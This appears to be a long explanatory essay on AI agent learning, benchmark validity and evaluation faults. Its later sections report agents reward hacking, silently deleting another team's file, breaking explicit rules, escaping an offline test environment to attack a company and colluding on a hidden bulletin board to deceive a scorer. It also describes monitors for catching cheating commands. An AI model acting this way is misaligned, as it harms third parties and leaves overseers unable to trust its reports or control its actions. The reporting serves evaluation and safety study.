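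Their favourite evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by trial and error. They also imagine a health agent that follows someone's sleep, heart rate and activity for months and adapts its advice. The agent could use the person's heart rate to check whether a training plan worked, whereas a human judge might approve the plan because it sounds sensible.

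The two examples need very different kinds of learning. A proof checker returns results quickly, and the agent can try again as many times as it needs to. By late 2026 developers were routinely training agents by reinforcement learning, so part of Silver and Sutton's proposal describes current practice. Learning for months from one person's life is a harder problem. The rewards come slowly, and illness or a new job could affect the user's sleep more than the health agent's advice does. The agent also can't repeat the same months with different advice and compare the results.

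Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, suggest commerce as a source of checkable rewards, such as whether a payment clears or a shipment arrives. Both work for Alibaba, which runs large online marketplaces and would benefit if they were right. They propose experiments that could prove them wrong but don't yet have results.

### The objection that agents don't learn on the job

Patel made the best-known version of this objection in June 2025, in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*. He argued that people's ability to build up context, study their own failures and make small improvements makes them useful at work, more than their raw intelligence does. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. Even the best instructions would not let a beginner play well on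 the first attempt.

Patel did see models improve during a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions became much better after he explained what was wrong with the early ones, but it had lost that understanding by the next session. He doubted that written summaries could preserve such understanding outside software engineering, where the code records much of what matters. He expected an AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and one that learns on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

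Karpathy agreed in the October interview that agents lacked continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills during use. "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it," he said. He expected the problems with agents to take about a decade to work through. He also suggested that people's brains turn the day's experience into lasting changes during sleep, while models have no such process and begin each conversation with an empty context window.

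The objection makes two claims that experiments can test separately. One is that a model with frozen weights can't learn something really new while it works. The other is that it can't keep what it learns and build on it over months. A good test of the first claim has existed since March 2026.

### ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning by playing

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, 110 of them private. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers also left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so the player starts with only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, fall and bump into each other. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

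The score rewards learning from few actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, the agent scores

S = (h / a)²

with a cap for agents that do better than the baseline. An agent that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, so an agent that completes three levels with twice the baseline number of actions scores 0.25 × 6/15 = 10%. Thinking doesn't count as an action.

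To set the baseline, the foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, with ten people on each candidate game. It considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that every person could solve all of them. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among people who completed it, so it excludes those who got stuck.

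When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A few weeks later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and found that models often identified what a single action did but drew the wrong conclusion about the whole game. Scores rose sharply after that analysis.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
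| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists the official scores, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the standard-harness results for the last three models. Smaller models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, scored 2.8%.

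The two columns differ in what the agent can remember. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and compacts long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July that, with those two features on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had officially got past the first.

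ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with its memory features on, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. When it had to rely on notes, it invented a shorthand for each game. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way it faces. Running Astra on the 55 games in the test set cost about $19,000, or some $340 per game. The human players cost about $13 per game, plus a $5 bonus for each one they finished.

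Special software can inflate such results. In the foundation's early tests, a harness built by researchers who had seen a few of the games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game. Their 99% was on the easier public games, and they reran games with low scores and kept the better result. The high scores in the table are stronger evidence because they come from private games.

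Developers could still have trained their models on similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that they trained models on puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC tests, which were static. A Gemini model used those tests' number code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code. The new private games are designed to differ from the public ones, so training on similar games should help less, but such training can't be ruled out.

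Even with that doubt, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model with frozen weights can't learn anything new. The best agents now work out the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it, in fewer actions than most people need. But these games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and people usually finish them in under ten minutes. Partly for these reasons, ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of AGI. A new employee, by contrast, takes months to learn which rules a manager cares about and gets no automatic signal when a task is complete.

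### Updating weights during use

Test-time training, which updates a model's weights for each new problem, once looked like the best approach to ARC puzzles. The system makes extra practice examples from the puzzle, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and trains on them briefly before answering. This method brought the top score in the 2024 ARC competition to 53.5%. The winning team in 2025, from NVIDIA, used it with a small model to score 24% on the harder second version.

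In 2026 an entry that learned only through notes did far better. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. It scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3, on the public leaderboards. One submission switches to different weights after six hours of games, but Frieder had trained those weights in advance. The results show that an agent can score well without updating its weights as it plays. However, its model has 176 billion parameters, while NVIDIA's had 4 billion, so the comparison doesn't show that notes are better than weight updates.

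Updating a model's weights can be worthwhile when a single problem is valuable enough. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, from January 2026, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept training an open model by reinforcement learning on the one problem it was trying to solve. The model improved a known bound in a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and wrote faster code for graphics chips, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The researchers needed only one excellent answer, so it didn't matter if the model got worse at other tasks.

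Training a model on new material tends to overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An agent that learns one company's expense rules by updating its weights could become worse at booking travel. Each customer would also need separate weights, or at least a separate set of changes to them, and the developer's safety tests would apply only to the original version. Notes are easier to manage, because a person can read a wrong note and delete it. An instruction that an attacker had planted in a web page would be much harder to find once it had altered the weights.

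Pooling everyone's experience avoids some of these problems. The company behind the coding tool Cursor described such a system in September 2025. It retrained its autocomplete model on whether users accepted the model's suggestions, and could complete a round of data collection and training in about two hours. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The model learned quickly from use, but it learned what programmers in general tend to accept, which is not the same as learning one person's job.

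### What Patel and Karpathy have said since

Karpathy soon became much more positive about agents. In January 2026 he wrote that he had done about 80% of his coding by hand in November but left about 80% of it to agents in December. In March he released autoresearch, a program in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, runs a five-minute experiment, keeps the change if the result improves, and tries again. The code gets better overnight while the agent's weights stay the same. This fits Patel's exception for software engineering, where the work can store much of what the agent has learned. It also doesn't contradict what Karpathy said about memory.

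In December 2025 Patel argued that if models were about to learn on the job, companies would have little reason to spend so much on training environments that teach them to use web browsers and spreadsheets in advance. He expected developers to announce some form of continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

Patel shortened his overall timeline for AI progress in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics.

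Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a proof checker can also supply unlimited rewards during training. Much of AI research has a similar advantage, since experiments produce numerical results. But an agent that files expense claims may not learn that it misread a rule until someone rejects the claim weeks later.

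## What chat-based tests leave out, and how well they predict agents

A program can grade a multiple-choice answer in a fraction of a second, but a mistake in an expense claim can take weeks to come to light. Single-answer tests are also far cheaper to run than agent tests. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 at less than two cents per question on most single-answer tests, compared with $0.38 to $1.89 per task on four agent tests. If a model's answers reliably predicted how it acts, few people would need the more expensive tests.

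### Fixed questions and votes

In a static benchmark, a model answers each question in a fixed set once, and the grader looks only at the answer. MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, has nearly 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. GPQA, from 2023, has 448 harder questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them so that searching the web would help very little. Skilled people from other fields got only 34% right, even with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question.

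That 34% is less impressive than it looks, because guessing alone gives 25%. If a model (or a person) knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, the expected score is

S = k + (1 − k)/4

A score of 34% therefore corresponds to knowing about 12% of the answers. Near the top of the scale, the tests stop separating the best models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted curves to the top scores up to 2025 and estimated that scores level off at about 94% on MMLU and 92% on GPQA Diamond, a widely used selection of the GPQA questions.

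Many requests to a chat model have no single right answer. Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, has its visitors vote instead. A visitor types a message, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor picks the better reply. The site then turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each model i has a strength θᵢ, and the chance that it beats model j is

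P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two equally strong models each win half the time, and a lead of 1 in strength gives a 73% chance of winning. The site finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. It then rescales them so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, which means a 100-point lead gives a 64% chance.

The formula assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. If model A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the formula multiplies the odds and predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time. That may be wrong if C is good at exactly what A is bad at. A model that writes good poems and poor code gets a rating somewhere in between, although Arena also publishes separate ratings for some kinds of request.

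Voters also see only the replies. In the dentist example, "I've moved your appointment to Thursday" could easily win more votes than "I don't have access to the clinic's system", even if the first reply is false.

### What an answer can't reveal

A test of single replies misses much of what an agent has to do. In a static test, the agent loop's history h is fixed in advance and one output is graded. In an agent test, the model's own actions produce most of the history, and the grader can inspect the state of the environment at the end.

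| What an agent has to do | In the dentist example | What a single reply reveals about it |
|---|---|---|
| Change something in a system | Move the booking and the calendar entry | Only a description of the steps, or a false claim to have taken them |
| Decide to look something up | Check which times are free on Thursday | Very little, because the question normally includes everything the model needs |
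| Recover from an error | Pick 16:15 after another patient takes 15:30 | Nothing, because no error message comes back |
| Ask the user | Check before taking a time the user didn't ask for | Whether the model asks, but not what it does with the reply |
| Know when to stop | Reopen the list of bookings before reporting success | Only where the text ends |

Test writers can cover some of this with a single question, for example by describing an error and asking for a fix, but few of the usual tests do. Song and colleagues sorted 19 static tests by the abilities they require. They judged that only one involves calling tools and only two involve recovering from errors, whereas all four of their agent tests involve error recovery.

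Turning an agent's task into a multiple-choice question also changes the task, because the question must have exactly one right answer, while the task may be done in several ways. *AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 multiple-choice questions made from 23 datasets on web browsing, robotics, games and similar activities. One candidate question showed a phone screen and asked for the next step in deleting an account with Lyft, a taxi app. The intended answer was to tap the Lyft icon, but opening the full list of apps and starting Lyft from there would also have worked. The researchers had to repair or drop questions like this.

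Tests made of single questions can make models look worse at acting than they are. The best of 22 models got only 58.5% of the AgentVQA questions right, and Claude Opus 4.8 got 35.5% of the web questions right. On a real website, an agent that clicks in the wrong place gets a new screenshot and can try again, but AgentVQA counts only the first answer. The benchmark also leaves out questions that were too easy, and keeps only about 22% of the original candidates. Its scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often Opus 4.8 would click in the wrong place on a real website.

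### When a model's words and actions differ

A safety test can itself put people at risk. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its tests had taken potentially harmful actions against real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters. Its security team found the actions while investigating unusual data transfers it had noticed during a routine test of hacking skills.

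A test that only asks questions could miss a model that calls an action harmful when asked about it but takes that action while working on a task. The model would get a good mark for its answer, and it wouldn't necessarily be hiding anything. A question about harm directs the model's attention to the harm, but during a long task the harm competes for attention with a goal and a lot of other text. Testers therefore need to observe a model doing tasks to find out whether it acts on its stated views.

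The difference can also be reversed. In the prompt-injection tests described earlier, agents repeated an attacker's false answer much more often than they made the change an attacker wanted.

### One correlation, two interpretations

Chat tests might still predict how well agents do, even if they don't observe any acting. A model that reasons well about chemistry may also plan well, in which case the two kinds of score would rise together. Researchers often check this with a rank correlation. They put n models in order on each test, and write d for the difference between a model's two positions:

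ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If two tests rank five models the same way except that the top two are swapped, ρ is 0.9.

Epoch AI calculated this correlation for every pair among more than a dozen benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI considers these correlations high and uses them to justify combining many benchmarks into a single index of capability.

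Gupta and colleagues compared how models rank on AgentVQA and on three general tests. The AgentVQA rankings had a correlation of 0.67 with those on MMMU-Pro (college-level questions with images), 0.59 with GPQA Diamond and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro (chart reading). The researchers consider these correlations low and conclude that general tests don't reliably predict skill as an agent.

So two nearly equal correlations, 0.68 and 0.67, are used to support different conclusions, the first that there is a single general ability and the second that there is a separate skill. Both readings are defensible. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a rank correlation of 0.68 means the model ahead on one test is also ahead on the other about 75% of the time. That is much better than chance, but relying on it to choose between two good models would be risky.

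Neither number directly measures how well chat tests predict performance on agent tests. Epoch AI's 0.68 is based on the categories mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with no category for agents. In AgentVQA, models answer multiple-choice questions about situations that agents face, but don't act in them.

### Close rivals and distant generations

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) seems to provide the strongest evidence that acting is separate from what general tests measure. It compared about a dozen models' scores on general tests with their scores on agent tests, and most of the correlations were negative. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real software faults, differed by up to 30 points. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on a school mathematics test on which DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92, but all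 three were about equally good at fixing software.

However, six models within two points of each other on MMLU can't reveal much about how MMLU relates to anything. Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of its general ability g and something specific to that test:

x = g + e,  y = g + f

If e and f are independent of g and of each other, each with variance 1, and g has variance σ², then

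correlation between x and y = σ²/(σ² + 1)

The correlation between the same two tests depends on how much general ability varies among the models being compared. It is 0.8 among models from many years, whose ability varies a lot (σ = 2), but only 0.2 among close rivals, whose ability varies much less (σ = 0.5).

Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own results. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other tests.

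The small number of models makes the results even less certain. If the true correlation is 0.2, a sample of a dozen models will give a negative one roughly a quarter of the time. Finding many negative correlations adds less evidence than it might seem to, because they all come from the same few models. A single model that happens to be weak at mathematics and strong as an agent lowers several of the correlations at once. Epoch AI's figures have the same weakness, since some of its pairs of benchmarks may share as few as five models. With five models, two unrelated tests would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

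Qin and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. Their general scores come from base models, which developers had not yet trained to follow instructions, while their agent scores come from the finished versions. Two base models with equal general scores can therefore end up with very different agent scores because one developer put more effort into agent training. This makes the study a poor test of whether a finished model's chat scores predict its agent scores, but it suggests that later training may add a good deal of skill that the base models' scores do not predict. A few models, including GLM-4.5, also did well on all the agent tests, from software repair to customer service, as one would expect if some of that skill carries over from one kind of agent work to another.

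Li and colleagues avoided the problem with base models by testing ten finished models on both static tests with long documents and agent tasks. On MRCR, a test of keeping track of repeated references in a long text, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 35.5. Their ranking reversed when they worked as agents, with Sonnet fixing 54% of the software faults and Gemini fixing 26%.

Across all ten models, the study found almost no relationship between the static tests and agents' results in coding and tool use. But its method is odd, because it correlates the sizes of the gaps between pairs of models and ignores which model in each pair is ahead. The ordinary rank correlation between the published averages for the long-document tests and the agent tasks is 0.37, and the model with the higher static average is also the better agent in 30 of the 45 pairs. With only ten models,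 the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.8, so these averages are compatible both with no relationship and with Epoch AI's 0.73.

### How much a single ability explains

Another way to look for a separate skill is to analyse many benchmarks together. Principal component analysis combines each model's benchmark scores into a weighted sum, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

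Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes scores on benchmarks created since 2023. The largest component accounts for about half the variation in scores. It appears to measure general capability, because science questions, programming, mathematics and games all have positive weights of similar size. The next component barely stands out from what random data would produce.

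| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in the next component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Simple physics in pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

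All the positive weights in this list belong to tests in which the model acts, as one would expect if acting were partly a separate skill. But the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the "Claudiness" in the title, so the component may reflect one company's priorities more than a natural division between abilities. It also measures a model's relative strengths rather than its overall ability, which is why GPT-5 is in the bottom five along with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 is a far better agent, but its scores on the other tests are higher still.

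Many scores in the analysis were missing, so Epoch AI estimated each one from the five most similar models. This may make the data look more orderly than they are.

Epoch AI considers two possible reasons for the large general component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves everything, so a better chat model would automatically be a better agent. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each skill separately, but they improve all of them because customers want them all, so all the scores rise. The benchmark results would look much the same in both worlds.

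Epoch AI saw Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. That description is now out of date, since teams of Claude agents wrote the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026. The improvement doesn't settle the question, because skill at coding may have carried over to mathematics, or Anthropic may have trained its models on more mathematics.

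Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, argues that the general component is getting weaker. Across four tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programming problems, one component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four later ones. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, partly because some now reason at length before answering.

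However, the general component stays above 90% when Krakauer analyses all the models together. The formula for close rivals predicts this kind of contrast, because models from one period differ less in general ability than models released over several years. Adjusting for release dates has a similar effect, reducing the general component from 90% to 77% on a set of five tests. That is still large, so the component reflects more than newer models being better at everything.

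The drop to 64% is weak evidence because it is based on only four models. Four models can produce at most three components, so the largest would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Scores on MMLU were also nearing their ceiling by then, so the remaining differences were mostly small and affected a lot by chance. Krakauer describes the statistical conclusions as provisional. They also concern only whether different chat skills are correlated, because none of the four tests involves acting.

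### Choosing questions that predict agents

If a general ability explains much of the variation, a few well-chosen questions should be enough to predict an agent's score. Song and colleagues tested this with a method called PACE. They started with about 60,000 questions from the 19 static tests, along with the results of 14 models on four agent benchmarks. For each agent benchmark, the method sets one model aside and finds 100 questions whose results track the agent scores of the other 13. It then fits a formula that is roughly

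predicted agent score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

where each x is the model's result on one question and each w is a weight. Finally, it uses the formula to predict the agent score of the model it set aside, and repeats the whole process for each of the 14 models.

| Agent benchmark | What the agent does | Average error | Pairs in which it picked the better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions using the web and other tools | 5.8 points | 83% |
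| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes faults in software | 2.1 points | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixes faults described partly in images | 2.2 points | 85% |
| SWT-bench | Writes tests that expose faults | 5.1 points | 90% |

The average error is 3.8 points, at much less than 1% of the cost of running the agents. The formula must be tested on a model that wasn't used to build it because, with 13 models and 60,000 questions, several hundred questions could correlate with the agent scores at more than 0.7 (or less than −0.7) purely by chance. A formula built on such questions would fit the 13 models closely but predict a fourteenth model's score poorly.

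Still, prediction errors can be small just because the models' scores are close together, which explains most of PACE's apparent accuracy on SWE-bench Verified. The correlation between predicted and actual scores there was 0.61. If the errors are distributed much like the scores, guessing the average score for every model would have been off by at most about 2.6 points, compared with 2.1 for PACE. The questions helped much more on GAIA, where the same calculation puts the error from guessing at up to about 9 points, compared with 5.8 for PACE.

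Fixing software in SWE-bench Verified involves only text, yet 65 of the 100 questions PACE selected to predict scores on it involve images. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already answer the coding questions, so visual puzzles distinguished between them better. PACE can also select questions that better agents tend to get wrong, since a reliable negative correlation is just as useful for prediction.

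PACE may work by picking up on how advanced a model is overall. Shoe size predicts reading ability among schoolchildren in a similar way, because both increase with age, but it doesn't show which child needs help with reading. If a developer trained a model heavily on visual puzzles, its predicted software-fixing score might rise even if the model got no better at fixing software. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for models unlike the original 14 and recommend updating the set regularly.

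Questions about an agent's own decisions relate more directly to its work. Qin and colleagues made nearly 6,000 questions from software projects, research tasks and recordings of successful agents. In one type, the model reads the first part of a software repair and chooses the next step. Base models' scores on these questions had a strong positive correlation with their finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, while their scores on the study's general tests did not.

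AgentVQA found a similar result. The ranking of 12 models on its spatial planning questions correlated at 0.895 with their ranking on one part of SpatialWorld, a test in which agents act in simulated environments. Rankings on its questions about other activities matched those on SpatialWorld less closely. A multiple-choice test can therefore predict agents' results quite well if its questions resemble what the agents do.

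Even these questions leave out an important part of an agent's work, which is dealing with mistakes it made itself 50 steps earlier. When a recording comes from a successful attempt, the model sees a history in which things have mostly gone well.

### Comparing models and knowing what they can do

These results are easiest to reconcile if models share a large general ability, but their skill at acting also depends on how developers trained them. Chat tests would then distinguish weak models from strong ones well, but be much less useful for choosing among the best few. This is consistent with high correlations across many years, low or even negative correlations among close rivals, and predictions that work well for models similar to those already tested.

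We can predict well which agent is better and still know little about what it can do. If every agent's score fell by half, all the rank correlations would stay the same. The best model on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch scored 0.5%. A company that wants to leave its expense claims to an agent needs to know whether the agent gets nine in ten right or one in three, and which kinds of mistake it makes. PACE does predict a score, but only because someone has already measured other agents' scores on the same benchmark.

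A static test also measures only the model, while an agent's score depends on its harness too. Claude Opus 4.7's WeaveBench results differed threefold between harnesses, but its MMLU score doesn't depend on the harness, so no formula based on that score could predict both results. Song and colleagues used the same harness for all 14 models, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves the harness's effect out of the data. Agent tests have faults of their own, but the only way to find out how a particular agent will perform is to run it.

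## How agents are tested and how the scores mislead

An agent's score depends on the test as well as the agent. Someone has to write the tasks, set up the computer, record each attempt, grade the result and average the grades, and a fault at any of these stages can change the score. Some faults make agents look worse than they are and others make them look better, and readers can't tell from the final percentage whether either has happened.

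### Writing the task and setting up the computer

A task has to be possible. Qian found that no agent could complete one OSWorld task involving the computer's battery percentage, because the virtual machine has no battery. A trial run before release would have caught this. Qian recommends trying a sample of tasks exactly as testers will use them and recording versions of the tasks, environments and grading programs. Otherwise, two agents tested a few months apart may have taken different versions of the test.

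A task that can be completed can still be a poor copy of real work. A simple check would accept a spreadsheet with the right totals typed in as plain numbers, but an accountant would send it back because the totals won't update when the data changes. Qian notes that almost no existing test checks whether professionals in the field would accept the result, and wants experts to write both the tasks and the grading standards.

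Tasks on live websites can also break after release. In AssistantBench, agents answer questions by searching the open web. One agent looking for somewhere to eat got an error from the search engine DuckDuckGo, then ran into a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, on Google. The attempt counted as a failure, although the agent never had a fair chance to find the answer. Private copies of websites avoid this problem, but they also remove some of the disorder agents meet in real use. The harness can also change a model's score by tens of points, so a score means little unless the tester names the harness.

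### Recording the attempt and grading the result

Nobody can check a grade later without a full record of the attempt. Qian had two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, judge 150 attempts with and without the screenshots. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of GPT-5.5's verdicts and 13 of Claude's. Among the attempts recorded as failures, GPT-5.5 recognised 14 correct solutions with the screenshots and 8 without them, while Claude recognised 10 and 6.

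Most grading programs compare the final result with what the task's author expected, so they can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. In WebArena, a test on copies of ordinary websites, an agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the benchmark marked the answer wrong.

A looser check can accept work that breaks the instructions. If a task requires a particular program and the grader checks only the finished file, an agent that used a different program will pass. Qian's rule is to accept every solution the task's wording allows and to check every condition it sets. A language model can grade more varied answers than a fixed program can, but someone then has to compare its grades with people's.

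### How often a recorded failure is wrong

Qian's 150 attempts were all ones that a benchmark had marked as failures. In 23 of them, or 15.3%, the agent wasn't at fault.

| Benchmark | Failures checked | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks that need images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
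| WorkArena (forms and records in business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 15.3% |

The two models judged every attempt. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the attempts, including every one on which the models had disagreed, without seeing the models' answers. On this harder set, Claude found wrong verdicts in 7.7% of cases and one human group found them in 20.2%, so the result depends partly on who is judging. The 95% confidence interval for the overall figure runs from 10.4% to 22.0%. The figures for single benchmarks are much less certain. If 10% of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain no wrong verdicts about 8% of the time.

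Of the other 127 attempts, 122 were genuine failures and 5 couldn't be settled from the evidence. Problems with checking and feedback caused 39.3% of the genuine failures, planning errors caused 35.2%, and grounding and other errors in carrying out actions caused 13.9%. The most common fault, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen still showed "No Results". The judges agreed less about causes than about verdicts. Also, 93 of the 150 attempts come from a collection published in 2025, so the best current agents may fail for different reasons.

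It would be a mistake to correct a benchmark's score with these figures alone. Let S be the reported score, w the share of recorded failures that were really correct, and v the share of recorded successes that were really wrong. The true share of correct work is then

S(1 − v) + (1 − S)w

At a score of 60%, if 10.7% of the attempts marked as failures were actually correct (w), counting them would add about 4 points. But if 7% of the attempts marked as successes were false (v), removing them would take away about the same amount. Qian didn't examine any attempts marked as successes, so the audit can't be used to estimate v. False successes matter more as agents improve. At a score of 90%, the same w adds only about 1 point, while a v of 7% takes away more than 6.

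### Passing without doing the task

An agent is reward hacking, or cheating, when it satisfies the grader without doing the task as intended. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched by Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of its runs that involved cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models is uncertain, but the gap between them and the worst is far too large to be chance.

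Cheating in these tests includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, the agent must free up space in a software file store that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A grader that checked only the free space would have given it full marks.

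These rates can't directly replace v in the formula. Gray Swan measures the share of all runs that involve cheating, whereas v is the share of successes that are false, and an agent can cheat and still fail. Opportunities to cheat also vary by task. Still, the rates differ enough that two agents with the same score may have earned it in very different ways.

Agents with internet access can also take the shortcut of looking up the answer. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information that the test's designers didn't intend it to have and that wouldn't exist in the real situation. For example, an agent fixing an old bug in public software might find the fix that the project's programmers published later. Blocking internet access prevents this, but it also rules out tasks that need a search. For those, Qian suggests dating the questions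 and answers and recording every source the agent opens.

Clear rules don't reliably stop agents from cheating. In its tests of hacking skills, AISI counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly banned. No instructions encouraged cheating, but The Decoder reports that every leading model in the study tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about banned actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them.

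The most serious known case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

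### Finding the one command that cheats

AISI used a language model to search its agents' trajectories for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. HackBench, a test that Meta released in October 2026, illustrates how hard this search is. Its 169 recordings of agents doing AI research average 264 commands each (杨, 2026, *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*). The median recording contains only one command used to cheat, which a monitor has to identify.

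HackBench scores monitors by F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged commands that really are cheating, with recall R, the share of cheating commands that the monitor flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

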